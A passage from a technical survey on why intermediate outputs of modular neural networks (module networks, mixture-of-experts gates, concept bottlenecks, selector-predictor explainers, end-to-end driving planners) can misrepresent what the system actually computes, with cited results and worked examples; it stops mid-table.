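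Text modules spread a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage, so they need a different score. If the annotators marked $N$ stretches of text as the correct output, and a module puts probability $P_i$ on stretch $i$, its error is

$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_i.$$

Suppose a passage mentions three field goals. A module that divides its probability equally among them has an error of about 3.3 (with natural logarithms). One that puts 0.98 on the longest and 0.01 on each of the others has an error of about 9.2. Even a perfect module has an error above zero when several stretches of text are correct, so these errors are comparable only on the same set of questions.

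The text network had an average error of 11.2 when trained only on questions, programs and answers. Adding supervision for the modules that pick out numbers and dates reduced the error to 6.5. This supervision came from automatic rules rather than hand labeling. It also reduced the error of modules it didn't directly supervise, from 13.7 to 7.6 for `find` and from 16.9 to 10.7 for `filter`. The F1 score of the final answers barely changed, rising from 65.3 to 65.7 out of 100.

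### Why the work moves

One cause is a later module that is capable enough to do an earlier module's work. The flexible counter received visual features of the boxes along with the earlier modules' probabilities, and it had enough weights to learn to recognise objects itself. In one example, it correctly counted three objects even though `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes.

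The counter that only adds has no weights and receives no visual features, so training can correct a wrong count only by changing the probabilities. The derivative of the count with respect to each probability is 1, so the error passes straight back to the earlier modules. But a plain sum counts an object twice if two boxes cover it, and twenty boxes that don't contain the object, each with a probability of 5%, add 1 to the count. The restricted counter has fewer than 300 weights and learns to ignore overlapping and unlikely boxes. It recovered 1.2 points of accuracy with no loss of overall faithfulness.

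A count of two is correct whichever two boxes `find` selects, which is probably one reason both versions stayed far below the ceiling of 0.89.

Another cause is that modern language networks give the modules a vector for each word that also depends on the words around it. In "red car", the vector for "car" can contain the information that the car is red, so `find[car]` can learn to return only red cars. `find` can therefore behave differently in two questions even when it is given the same word. In one example, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because the sentence was about llamas eating and the ones in the picture weren't eating.

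To prevent this, Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the words a module wasn't supposed to use, then computed the vectors. With the restricted counter, this raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, presumably because context helps with the final answer even though it lets modules do each other's work. When they also pretrained `find` and `filter` on another set of labelled images, faithfulness reached 0.47 and about half of the lost accuracy came back.

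Work can also move into a module that goes directly from the passage to an answer, without intermediate steps. Subramanian and colleagues included such a module, called `extract-answer`, in one text network. Designers may want one because some questions need reasoning that none of the other modules can do. But whenever the parser chooses it, the other modules get no training from that question, and the shared language network learns to do the reasoning internally. Removing `extract-answer` lowered the error of the remaining modules from 9.5 to 6.9, but it also lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

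A module may also take on work because the designers left out the module that should do it. The intended program for finding the longest touchdown is `find-max-num(find[touchdown])`, where `find` returns all the touchdowns and `find-max-num` picks the longest. Without `find-max-num`, the program is just `find[touchdown]`, and `find` has to return only the longest touchdown to get the answer right. A network without sorting and comparison modules had an error of 8.4, compared with 6.5 for the full network with supervised modules and 11.2 for the full network without supervision. Because the error was lower than that of the unsupervised full network, this comparison is weaker evidence than the others.

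### The right module may be there and still have nothing to do

Including the missing module doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. In *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) found that when a question asked for the longest field goal, `find[field goal]` often returned only that one, even though `find-max-num` came next in the program. The answer was still correct because `find-max-num` had only one item to choose from, but this made `find` of little use for counting field goals.

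Gupta and colleagues addressed this by pairing questions that share a step. Both "Who kicked the longest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" need a list of all the field goals. The researchers linked such questions to a new one, "What were the field goals?", and added a loss that penalises differences between the outputs of `find`. They didn't need to know the answer to the new question or the correct output of `find`.

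They tested this on a subset of the data with only three kinds of question:

| Kinds of question with added pairs | Answer F1 on counting | Faithfulness error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Longest and shortest | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Longest and counting | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| Longest, shortest and counting | 58.8 | 25.9 |

Pairing only the "longest" and counting questions allowed a shortcut. The network could make `find` return the longest field goal for both the original "longest" question and its new partner, and still satisfy the added loss. Adding "shortest" questions would make this shortcut produce wrong answers. But with only "longest" and "shortest" questions, `find` could still leave out every field goal in between.

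On the full data, pairing reduced the faithfulness error from 46.3 to 13.0 and also raised the answer score from 70.3 to 73.5. These faithfulness errors are on a different scale from those in the 2020 study.

### Do faithful modules cope better with new questions?

In Subramanian and colleagues' tests on images, more faithful networks did no better than less faithful ones on programs longer than any in training, programs with more `filter` steps, or programs with a new combination of modules. The least faithful network tended to do best. This is surprising, because a `find` module that returns all the dogs would seem to work in more programs than one that returns only the black ones. But the most faithful network tested had a faithfulness score of only 0.47, so the results provide little evidence about how a fully faithful one would do.

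The result on text was very different. Subramanian and colleagues trained a network on questions about maximums and "greater than", and tested it on questions about minimums and "less than". Its answer score was 32.3 without supervised modules and 78.3 with them. A `find` module that returns only the longest touchdown can't help answer a question about the shortest, which may explain much of the gap. But the supervised network also had more information to learn from, so faithfulness may not explain all of it.

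Gupta and colleagues found smaller gains without labelling any intermediate outputs. Pairing raised the answer score from 29.5 to 47.2 on a new kind of arithmetic question, and from 55.6 to 62.3 on questions that require filtering a list and then picking the largest or smallest remaining item. A network without modules scored 44.1 and 59.3, but the test sets were small, so the paired network's lead over it could be due to chance.

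How finely designers divide the work also matters. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) got much better results on new combinations in three image data sets by adjusting the degree of modularity, especially in the part that first processes the image.

### When a gate divides the work

In a gated modular network, the designers don't assign jobs to the modules at all. Several modules, called experts, receive the same input, and a further module, the gate, decides how much each one counts. If expert $i$ outputs $o_i$ and the gate gives it the weight $p_i$, the system outputs

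$$y = \sum_i p_i o_i.$$

Engineers hope training will divide the work sensibly, for example by assigning different experts to different classes of image. They could then trace an error either to the gate or to one expert.

In *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks*, Krishnamurthy and Watkins (2021) found that expert modules divided the work on a toy problem with six clusters of points. On handwritten digits, however, a system with five experts used only three, and one of those handled most of the images. When the researchers mixed digits with pictures of clothing, one expert handled both sandals and the digit 4.

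Joint training had missed a good way to divide the digits among the experts. To test whether a clean division could be learned and whether it would lead to more errors, the researchers trained each of five experts on just two digits, froze them, and trained a gate to choose between them. The gate learned to send each digit to the right expert. The researchers then froze that gate and trained new experts from scratch. This system learned faster and made fewer errors on digits than the one with the jointly trained gate.

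Krishnamurthy and Watkins think one expert takes over because it learns a little faster early on, so the gate gives it more weight and it gets more training, which leaves the others with too few examples. In a toy test with two experts, the one with the higher learning rate did take over more of the examples. The researchers used small networks and call their experiments preliminary.

In the extreme case, one expert does everything and the gate has no effect. An expert can also give the same class for every input, so that the gate does the classifying. Adding a loss that balances the use of the experts made them share the work more equally, but didn't divide it cleanly. The digit 7, for example, still went to two experts.

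Many large language models contain gates and experts of this kind in their layers. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, examined three such models on questions from nine subject areas. The most heavily used experts were mostly the same in every area, although people often assume that experts specialise by subject. The average overlap was about 0.87, where 1 means identical sets. In one layer, four of 64 experts received 70.5% of the gate's weight. The researchers usually recorded the gate's choices only at the last token of a question, which may be similar in every subject, so the overlap could be lower elsewhere in the text.

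When Wang and colleagues switched off the dominant experts in a single layer, the share of correct answers fell from 0.39 to between 0.03 and 0.12, depending on the layer. They didn't switch off other experts for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the drop was specific to the dominant ones.

*RouterInterp* (2026) instead describes each expert as specialising in several narrow, largely unrelated topics. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether the gate's choices reflect subjects at all. But designers can impose a division. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), training on the task alone or with a balancing loss spread each task over many experts. Adding a loss on the gate sent most of each task to one expert, with about the same accuracy.

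### Programs that call ready-made modules

*A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) places newer systems such as ViperGPT and VisProg in the tradition of neural module networks. These systems use a language model to write a program that calls pretrained vision models. As long as the parts aren't trained together, training can't cause one to take over another's task, but a single part may still solve most of the problem.

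*Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023) found that modules in ViperGPT can take over each other's work. One of its five modules, BLIP-2, is a general model that can answer questions about images directly, much as `extract-answer` does for text. BLIP-2 alone often outperformed the whole system or accounted for most of its performance. Yet ViperGPT kept about 84–87% of its performance without BLIP-2, so the other modules could do much of BLIP-2's work.

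The program itself can also be wrong and still give the right answer. In *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had people check 100 programs that had answered correctly. Of these, 33 were wrong, and about 23 needed major rewriting. The programs came from CodeLlama-7B, a small model by today's standards, so the share of wrong programs may be lower for newer models.

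*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) found very few faulty programs in VisProg, where most errors came from the vision models. The two findings may not conflict, because an analysis of errors can miss faulty programs that happen to give correct answers.

Panagopoulou and colleagues looked for such programs by running every program on newly generated images with known answers. Choosing the program that passed the most tests cut the number of programs that were right for the wrong reasons by 40%. They also used the test results as a reward for training the language model that writes the programs, and accuracy was on average 1.3 points higher than when they rewarded correct final answers.

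## Outputs that carry more than their label says

When `find` returns only the black dogs, comparing its output with hand-drawn boxes shows that the brown dog is missing. Other intermediate outputs match their labels in every comparison but also give the next module information that the labels don't account for. Researchers have studied this leakage most closely in two designs that people chose because they expected the intermediate outputs to be easy to read.

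In a concept bottleneck model, such as Koh and colleagues' bird and knee systems, a network $g$ produces concept scores and a classifier $f$ sees only those scores. The joint loss, $L_Y + \lambda L_C$, penalises wrong answers and, with weight $\lambda$, wrong concepts. Neither term penalises a concept score for carrying information beyond its concept.

### The difference between 0.91 and 0.94

Suppose a system has to tell apart four equally common birds, and its only concept is "black wings".

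| Bird | True label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 0.91 |
| Grackle | 1 | 0.94 |
| Cardinal | 0 | 0.05 |
| Bluebird | 0 | 0.05 |

The rounded concept score is correct for every bird. A person would read both 0.91 and 0.94 as "black wings, fairly sure". But the classifier can learn that a score above 0.925 means a grackle, which is information that the label "black wings" doesn't contain.

With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering the crow's score from 0.94 to 0.91 adds only about 0.03 to the concept loss on each crow. Using this code to tell crows from grackles, instead of guessing, reduces the answer loss by about 0.69 on each crow and each grackle. The code therefore lowers the total loss unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 43, and even then the network could use a smaller gap between the two scores.

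It also makes corrections risky. If an engineer sees that the crow's wings are black and sets the score to 1, the score becomes more accurate. But it is now above 0.925, so the classifier wrongly changes its answer from crow to grackle.

### Measuring the extra information

The natural unit for leakage is the bit. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, which is 2 bits for four equally common birds. The mutual information $I(a; b)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use these to define leakage towards the task. If $\hat c_i$ is the score for concept $i$ and $c_i$ is its true label, then

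$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\big(0,\ I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)\big)}{H(y)}.$$

In the example, the true label divides the birds into two pairs, so it gives 1 bit about the species. The score also separates the crow from the grackle, so it gives 1.5 bits. The leakage is $(1.5 - 1)/2 = 0.25$.

A score can also carry information about another concept. The measure for this first puts the information that two quantities share on a scale from 0 to 1,

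$$N(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}},$$

and then compares the two scores with the two true labels:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ N(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big).$$

Suppose the system also correctly reports the concept "long tail", which is true of the grackle and the cardinal. Whether a bird actually has black wings doesn't reveal its tail length, but a wing score of 0.94 means a long tail and 0.91 means a short one. The leakage between the two concepts is about 0.41. Parisini and colleagues suggest that networks benefit from such leakage because it gives them a backup when one concept is hard to predict.

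Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, treat all the concepts together. Their measure is

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

or what the scores add about the answer for someone who already knows every true concept. (For the four birds, with wings as the only concept, it is half a bit.) To estimate it, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, and compare how uncertain the two are. This can catch a code spread over several concepts, such as one in which the answer depends on whether the last digits of two scores match. Looking at one concept or one pair at a time could miss such a code completely. However, the estimate depends on how good the two classifiers are. It sometimes came out negative, which is impossible for a true quantity of information, and all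 the tests used synthetic data.

Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two systems on images of simple 3D shapes, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ and one with $\lambda = 0.01$. Both predicted the concepts and the final answers almost perfectly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first system's accuracy stayed at 100% and the second's dropped to about 33%. The second system's classifier had relied on details of the predicted scores that the true labels don't have. Across eight data sets, systems with more leakage towards the task tended to lose more accuracy in this test, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

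### Raising the weight on the concepts

The obvious remedy is to increase $\lambda$. Parisini and colleagues trained systems with low, medium and high values of $\lambda$ on several data sets and found that leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose. Makonnen and colleagues found the same trend in a preliminary experiment using their own measure.

But leakage levelled off above zero. Once $\lambda$ reached about 10, the system often learned the task poorly, or leakage rose again. Leakage may have stayed above zero partly because a smaller gap between scores carries the same message with a smaller penalty, as in the crow and grackle example.

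How far leakage can be reduced depends on the form of the scores. Some systems pass on logits, the unbounded numbers that a network normally converts into probabilities. Logits can carry more extra information than probabilities, and raising $\lambda$ had less effect on systems that used them. On a small synthetic task with $\lambda = 5$, a system that passed on probabilities and one that passed on logits both predicted over 99% of the concepts correctly. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones did not lower the first system's accuracy on the final task, but it lowered the second's by 30 percentage points.

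Leakage also rises when the concepts don't contain enough information for the task. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also rose in 7 of 9 comparisons when the classifier was too simple for the task. A classifier that can only add up weighted concepts can't represent a rule like "one or the other but not both", so the concept network has to do part of the calculation and encode the result in the scores. Subramanian and colleagues' `find` module did something similar when the designers left out the module that should have picked the longest touchdown.

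### Leakage without joint training

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage can occur even in sequential training, where the concept network never receives a signal from the final answer and so training does not push it to build a code.

They trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct label for both concepts was always "no". A classifier given these concepts should do no better than chance, which is 50%. They trained the concept network first, froze it, and then trained the classifier on its probabilities, and the classifier reached 69% accuracy.

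This works because a probability also reflects how close an image is to the boundary the network has drawn around a concept. A 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it gets a slightly higher score even though neither is a 4. The concept network hasn't encoded the answer on purpose, but the classifier can learn to use whatever the scores happen to contain. (Training the two networks separately closes this route, because the classifier then learns only from true concepts.)

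A concept-based system can be accurate even if its concepts are meaningless and have nothing to do with the task. Mahinpei and colleagues defined each concept by randomly dividing the space of possible images in two and labeling each image by the side it fell on. Using the predicted probabilities of 100 such concepts, their model classified digits as odd or even with 92.4% accuracy, not far below the 99% of a network given the pixels.

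Some designers add units without labels, hoping they will capture whatever the labelled concepts leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was whichever value occurred at least twice. Someone who knows only two of the three can be right 75% of the time, but a jointly trained system with labels for only two was more than 90% accurate when $\lambda$ was 0.1 or less. When an unlabelled unit was added, it didn't reliably come to represent the missing concept, and the two labelled units still carried information about it.

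Forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated didn't work either, since two outputs can have zero correlation and still share a lot of information.

### Yes-or-no concepts and what they cost

A more drastic solution is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the classifier, so 0.91 and 0.94 both become 1. Parisini and colleagues trained systems with these rounded scores, called hard concepts, and measured leakage close to zero on all their data sets.

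Mahinpei and colleagues are less optimistic. When they gave a classifier the true yes-or-no values of their 100 random concepts, it still classified digits as odd or even with 78.3% accuracy. The two results are compatible because the random labels contain information about the digits, whereas Parisini and colleagues count only information that goes beyond the true label. A rounded output can add such information only through its mistakes, for example if the network wrongly predicts black wings for one species and the classifier learns to recognise the error.

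A serious drawback of hard concepts is that they lose any information missing from the concept list. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the true values of the remaining ones fell from 100% to about 84% on both birds and skin lesions. On three synthetic tasks it fell to between 66% and 79%. Rounding also turns both 0.51 and 0.99 into 1, so the classifier receives the same input for a guess as for a near certainty. And because rounding blocks the gradient, designers usually train the two networks separately, so one can't adapt to the other.

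Mahinpei and colleagues still see a use for graded scores. If graded scores predict the answer much better than hard concepts do, the list of concepts is probably incomplete, and an expert can look for what is missing.

### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers have been wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. A concept list is complete if the image adds almost nothing about the answer once the concepts are known, or $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$. Real lists rarely come close, because labels are expensive and it is hard to know beforehand which concepts a task will need. For example, a system without a concept for scales will have trouble recognising reptiles. The paper argues that the missing information has to reach the classifier somehow, unless people will accept a large drop in accuracy.

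He therefore proposes to control leakage instead of eliminating it. Suppose each concept's representation $\hat C_i$ divides into a part $\bar C_i$, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a remainder $R_i$. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C), \qquad I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ means all the concepts except $i$. Under the first condition, the remainders contain everything about the answer that the true concepts leave out. Under the second, the correctable part of a concept tells the classifier as much as the true concept would, so the information about the concept hasn't moved into the remainder.

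To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds another loss to training. It sets every concept to its true value and then penalises wrong answers:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

This discourages the code in the crow example. The classifier now receives a wing score of exactly 1 for both crows and grackles, so it has to tell them apart using something that a correction doesn't overwrite. He proves that, under some assumptions about the classifier and the corrections, minimising this loss is equivalent to satisfying the first condition. For the second condition, he only hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions and that using the corrected concept is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

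His main test used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. It compared a separately trained concept bottleneck to a hybrid trained with a strong weight on $L_{\text{int}}$. The hybrid also had 500 unlabelled units, which form a large bypass around the concepts.

| | Separately trained | Hybrid with bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept quality (AUC) | 0.939 | 0.937 |

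AUC is the chance that a bird with the concept gets a higher score than a bird without it. The hybrid was far more accurate, its concepts were about as good, and its accuracy improved when the researcher corrected them. The two classifiers also shared most of their highest-weighted concepts, with an average of 4.3 of the top five in common for each species. Two separately trained systems that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5. Without the extra loss, the two classifiers shared 2.0.

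These results are evidence against the claim that leakage necessarily spoils corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that it can, because several leaky designs barely responded to corrections until he added $L_{\text{int}}$. Leakage therefore remains a risk in ordinary joint training.

His reply to the charge that leaky systems are harder to interpret is less convincing. He argues that critics haven't given a testable definition of interpretability, that leaky systems do well on the usual measures, and that no system can fully explain its answers when the concept list is incomplete. But the separately trained system's answers do follow from its concept scores, even though many of those answers are wrong. The hybrid identifies many more birds, largely because of units that have no names. Comparing the five largest weights reveals little about the combined effect of 500 small ones. The user gets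 a partial explanation of a better answer, which may often be a good trade, but the user should know that the explanation is partial.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the system may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to the grade. Benign leakage would keep the information about spread separate from the grade score, but the doctor still couldn't see that the recommendation depended on spread.

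A correction can also improve the answer partly for reasons unrelated to the concept's meaning. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga cites as leaky systems that respond well to corrections, produce two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. Their training includes such corrections. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five data sets, the vector that matched the truth had come to contain more information about the answer than the other one. A correction can then improve the answer partly because it selects the more informative vector, whatever the concept means. The hybrid doesn't have this particular problem, because correcting a concept doesn't change the hybrid's unlabelled units.

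Espinosa Zarlenga accepts two safety concerns as legitimate but leaves them open. Leaked information may include coincidences in the training data, such as the background of a photograph, and corrections may stop working when conditions change after training. He rightly says that learning from coincidences is a problem for neural networks generally, but people often choose a concept bottleneck to spot such coincidences, and an unlabelled bypass hides them.

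### When one module picks the words

Selector-predictor systems, the other readable design, explain an answer by pointing to part of the input. A selector reads a whole text, such as a review, and passes on a few words or a sentence. A predictor receives only that selection and predicts whether the review is positive. Designers train the two together to produce correct answers and limit how much the selector may pass on. According to *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), these systems are attractive because they guarantee that words outside the selection contribute nothing to the prediction.

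The guarantee holds for the predictor, but the selector has access to the whole review. Suppose every review contains at least one comma and one period. The selector could classify the review itself and pass on a comma if it is positive or a period if it is negative. The predictor would only have to learn which mark stands for which label. The user would be given a punctuation mark as the explanation, but every answer would be correct and every selection as short as possible, so no other solution would have a lower loss.

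Any choice can serve as a code in this way. Picking one word out of 100 can convey up to $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, and a yes-or-no answer needs only one bit. The selector then does all the classifying and the predictor copies the result, much as the concept module did the classifying in one of the reasoning shortcuts for XOR.

### A blank that carries the answer

When the input is a table of numbers, the selector usually produces a mask that marks each feature as kept or removed, and the system replaces removed features with 0. The predictor can see where the zeros are. Ten features allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns of zeros, any of which could stand for an answer. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, credit Jethani and colleagues with first identifying this kind of leakage in 2021, and extend the analysis to features that switch between rules.

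Their example is a café. Below 20 degrees, its profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate, and on warmer days it depends on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. Temperature matters every day because it determines which rule applies. But the training loss also charges for each feature the selector keeps:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x_S)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[|S|\big],$$

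where $S$ is the set of kept features. The selector can save that charge by removing the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a temperature of 0 means "warm". Accuracy stays the same and the loss goes down, but the explanations for warm days no longer mention the temperature.

Ellinson and colleagues prove that a system can leave a switch feature out of its explanations at least as often as the feature is in its most common setting. If 80% of days are warm, the temperature can be missing from at least 80% of explanations. It could even be missing from all of them, because whether an explanation keeps hot chocolate or iced tea already shows which rule applies.

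To see whether trained systems do this, they generated data in which the sign of one feature decided which of two formulas produced the answer. Both signs were equally common, so a system could hide the feature half the time. They compared their own system, Hide&Seek, with three earlier ones:

| System | How often it kept the switch feature | Typical running time |
|---|---|---|
| INVASE | about 51% | 79 minutes |
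| L2X | about 58% | 3 seconds |
| REAL-x | 100% | 76 seconds |
| Hide&Seek | 100% (median) | 5 seconds |

INVASE was close to the theoretical figure. It normally found between 83% and 90% of the relevant features in these tests. When the researchers counted the switch feature as found every time, the share rose to more than 99%, so almost all of its misses came from the code.

REAL-x prevents the selector and predictor from developing a code by training the predictor first, on inputs with randomly chosen features removed. The predictor therefore learns to interpret missing features before the selector is trained. But it must handle every possible combination of missing features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

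Hide&Seek keeps joint training but changes what a blank looks like. For each feature $j$, the predictor receives

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\hat x_j,$$

where $m_j$ is a mask value between 0 and 1, and $\hat x_j$ is a random value drawn from the feature's usual range of values. A removed temperature now looks like an ordinary temperature from some other day. In principle, the replacement should also fit the features that the selector kept, because a freezing day with high sales of iced tea would look suspicious. Drawing such values is difficult, so Hide&Seek draws each feature independently. This makes a code harder to learn without ruling it out. In tests with strongly correlated features, the system still found the switch more than 99.4% of the time.

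Random replacement hides which features are missing, but the selector can still choose a feature for its value. Suppose the answer is the result of a coin flip, and one input feature is the result of another, unrelated flip. If the selector keeps that feature only when it matches the answer, and a random flip replaces it otherwise, the predictor sees a match 75% of the time. Training would normally lead the selector to keep the feature that gives the answer outright, but if showing that feature carried a large penalty, the selector could use the unrelated flip instead at a lower penalty.

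The results were also weaker on real customer data from a credit card company, where many features are closely related. With artificial answers that again depended on a switch, 28% to 39% of the features Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant, although it still had the best overall scores on these tasks. In one task without a switch, INVASE made no mistakes, while Hide&Seek found only 67% of the relevant features. Hide&Seek's selections are also less clear-cut because its mask is graded. A feature with a mask value of 0.3 counts as removed, but the predictor still receives 30% of it, mixed with noise.

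### Stuck on the wrong sentence

The comma code has the lowest possible loss, so better training wouldn't remove it. A selector and predictor can also settle on a poor choice that does have a higher loss than the right one. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* explains this with a text of two sentences, where the first is the better guide to the answer. The losses might be:

| | Predictor used to sentence 1 | Predictor used to sentence 2 |
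|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

If the selector starts by picking the second sentence, the predictor adapts to that choice and the loss is 2. If only the selector switched to the first sentence, the loss would rise to 10, because the predictor hasn't learned to use it. If only the predictor changed, the loss would be 20. Neither module can lower the loss by changing alone, although changing both together would bring it down to 1.

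For a fixed predictor, the average loss is linear in the probability $p$ that the selector picks the first sentence. For the two predictors here, the losses are $20 - 19p$ and $2 + 8p$. If the predictor always adapts as well as it can, the loss is the lower of these two lines, which peaks where they cross, at $p = 2/3$. Training that starts below the peak goes down to $p = 0$, the wrong sentence, and training that starts above it goes to $p = 1$. The same argument shows that the loss is concave for any number of predictors and sentences, with its low points at the extremes.

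The researchers produced this effect on purpose with beer reviews, using the text to predict the rating for aroma or for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). The first sentence usually describes the beer's appearance and is almost never the right one to select. They trained the predictor on first sentences alone for 20 passes through the data, then trained both modules together. The selector then picked the first sentence in 80.5% of reviews for aroma and in all reviews for palate.

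In another test, they added a comma to the start of 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, and a period to the start of the rest. This clue was already in the data, unlike the comma code above, which the selector had to invent. It was a weaker clue than the right sentences, but the selector still chose the first sentence, with its punctuation mark, in 99.9% of reviews for aroma and 100% for palate. Accuracy was 83.3% and 82.0%, compared with 84.2% and 83.8% on the original reviews, so someone looking only at accuracy would hardly have noticed the problem.

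Their remedy adds a second predictor during training that reads the whole text but gives each part a different weight. Every sentence always gets some weight, so training can reveal that an ignored sentence is useful. The selector learns from this predictor, while an added loss keeps the two predictors' answers close. The designers discard the extra predictor after training. With the planted punctuation, the remedy reduced how often the selector picked the first sentence to about 30% for both aroma and palate. It failed in the hardest case, palate with 20 passes of misleading training, where the selector still picked the first sentence 97% of the time. On the original reviews, the selections agreed better with human choices for aroma and palate, and accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

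## Correct outputs that the later stage does not use: the case of driving

The classifier in a concept bottleneck receives the labelled scores, but in many driving systems trained end to end, the planner never receives the boxes and maps that people see on a screen. Separate branches compute these outputs from the same internal vectors that the planner uses, so they can be accurate without affecting where the car goes.

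### How UniAD is built

Work on this problem usually starts from UniAD, a research system from 2023. It has modules for tracking road users, mapping lanes, forecasting motion, predicting which patches of ground will be occupied, and planning. Learned vectors called queries connect the modules (Lan and Hao, 2024, *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia*).

A network first turns the camera images into a bird's-eye-view grid of the area around the car. Each cell contains a vector of unlabeled numbers. A query then collects information from the grid about one car or one piece of road. A small decoder turns the query into a box or a lane line that people can look at, while later modules receive the query itself. UniAD's planner also has direct access to the grid.

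As in a jointly trained concept bottleneck, designers add a weighted loss for each task to the loss on the final result. Here, the final loss measures how far the planned path is from the one a human driver took. The added losses keep the displayed outputs accurate, but they don't make the planner use those outputs.

A little algebra shows how much freedom is left. In a similar system by Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, the decoder describes each road user with seven numbers, for position, size, heading and velocity. Suppose the query $q$ has 256 entries and the decoder is a matrix $B$, so that the displayed box is $Bq$. For any change $\delta$ with $B\delta = 0$,

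$$B(q + \delta) = Bq.$$

Such changes form a space of at least 249 dimensions. None of them moves the box or affects its loss, but any of them could change the plan. If human drivers often slowed down near a certain kind of building, the query for a car parked outside could also record the building, and the planner could brake for it. The box around the parked car would still be exactly right. (Real decoders aren't linear, but seven numbers still can't determine 256.)

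### Recorded drives and simulated ones

Open-loop evaluation, the most common test, makes it hard to tell whether a planner uses the scene at all. The system receives a recording and plans a path, usually for the next three seconds, and researchers measure the distance between that path and the one the human driver took. The car never follows the plan. In closed-loop evaluation, a simulated car follows the plan, so a small error changes the next camera images. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, warn that open-loop distances often fail to measure whether a system avoids collisions or recovers from its own mistakes.

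A simple network called AD-MLP shows how weak the open-loop test can be. Its only input is the car's own recent motion, with no camera images. Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) tested it in *PARA-Drive* on nuScenes, a standard set of recorded drives. Its path was on average 0.56 metres from the human driver's, the same as for their own camera-based system. In most of the recordings the car is going straight ahead, so its current speed is a good guide to where it will be in three seconds.

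Weng and colleagues also tested 686 moments when the car was turning or changing lanes. The average distances were still similar, at 0.94 metres for AD-MLP and 0.91 for their system, but AD-MLP's planned paths hit something in 0.94% of cases, compared with 0.14% for theirs. Collision rates can also mislead. UniAD's original scoring method ignored the direction the car was facing and used a coarse grid, so it counted even the human drivers' own paths as collisions 0.38% of the time. Weng and colleagues corrected both problems before running the experiments below.

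### Cutting the links to the planner

Weng and colleagues removed UniAD's connections one at a time and found that two were harmful. One passed lane queries to the motion forecaster, and the other adjusted the finished plan to avoid areas that the occupancy module predicted would be occupied. Without them, the average distance fell from 0.83 to 0.53 metres and the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.13%.

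Next, they cut the link from the motion forecaster to the planner, so the planner received only the grid and a route command such as "turn left". The distance rose slightly, to 0.57 metres, and the collision rate to 0.20%. The planner could evidently get most of the information it needed from the grid.

To compare displayed outputs with the vectors behind them, the researchers then took the grid away from the planner and gave it one other input at a time:

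| Planner's input besides the route command | Collisions | Distance from human path |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.88% | 4.66 m |
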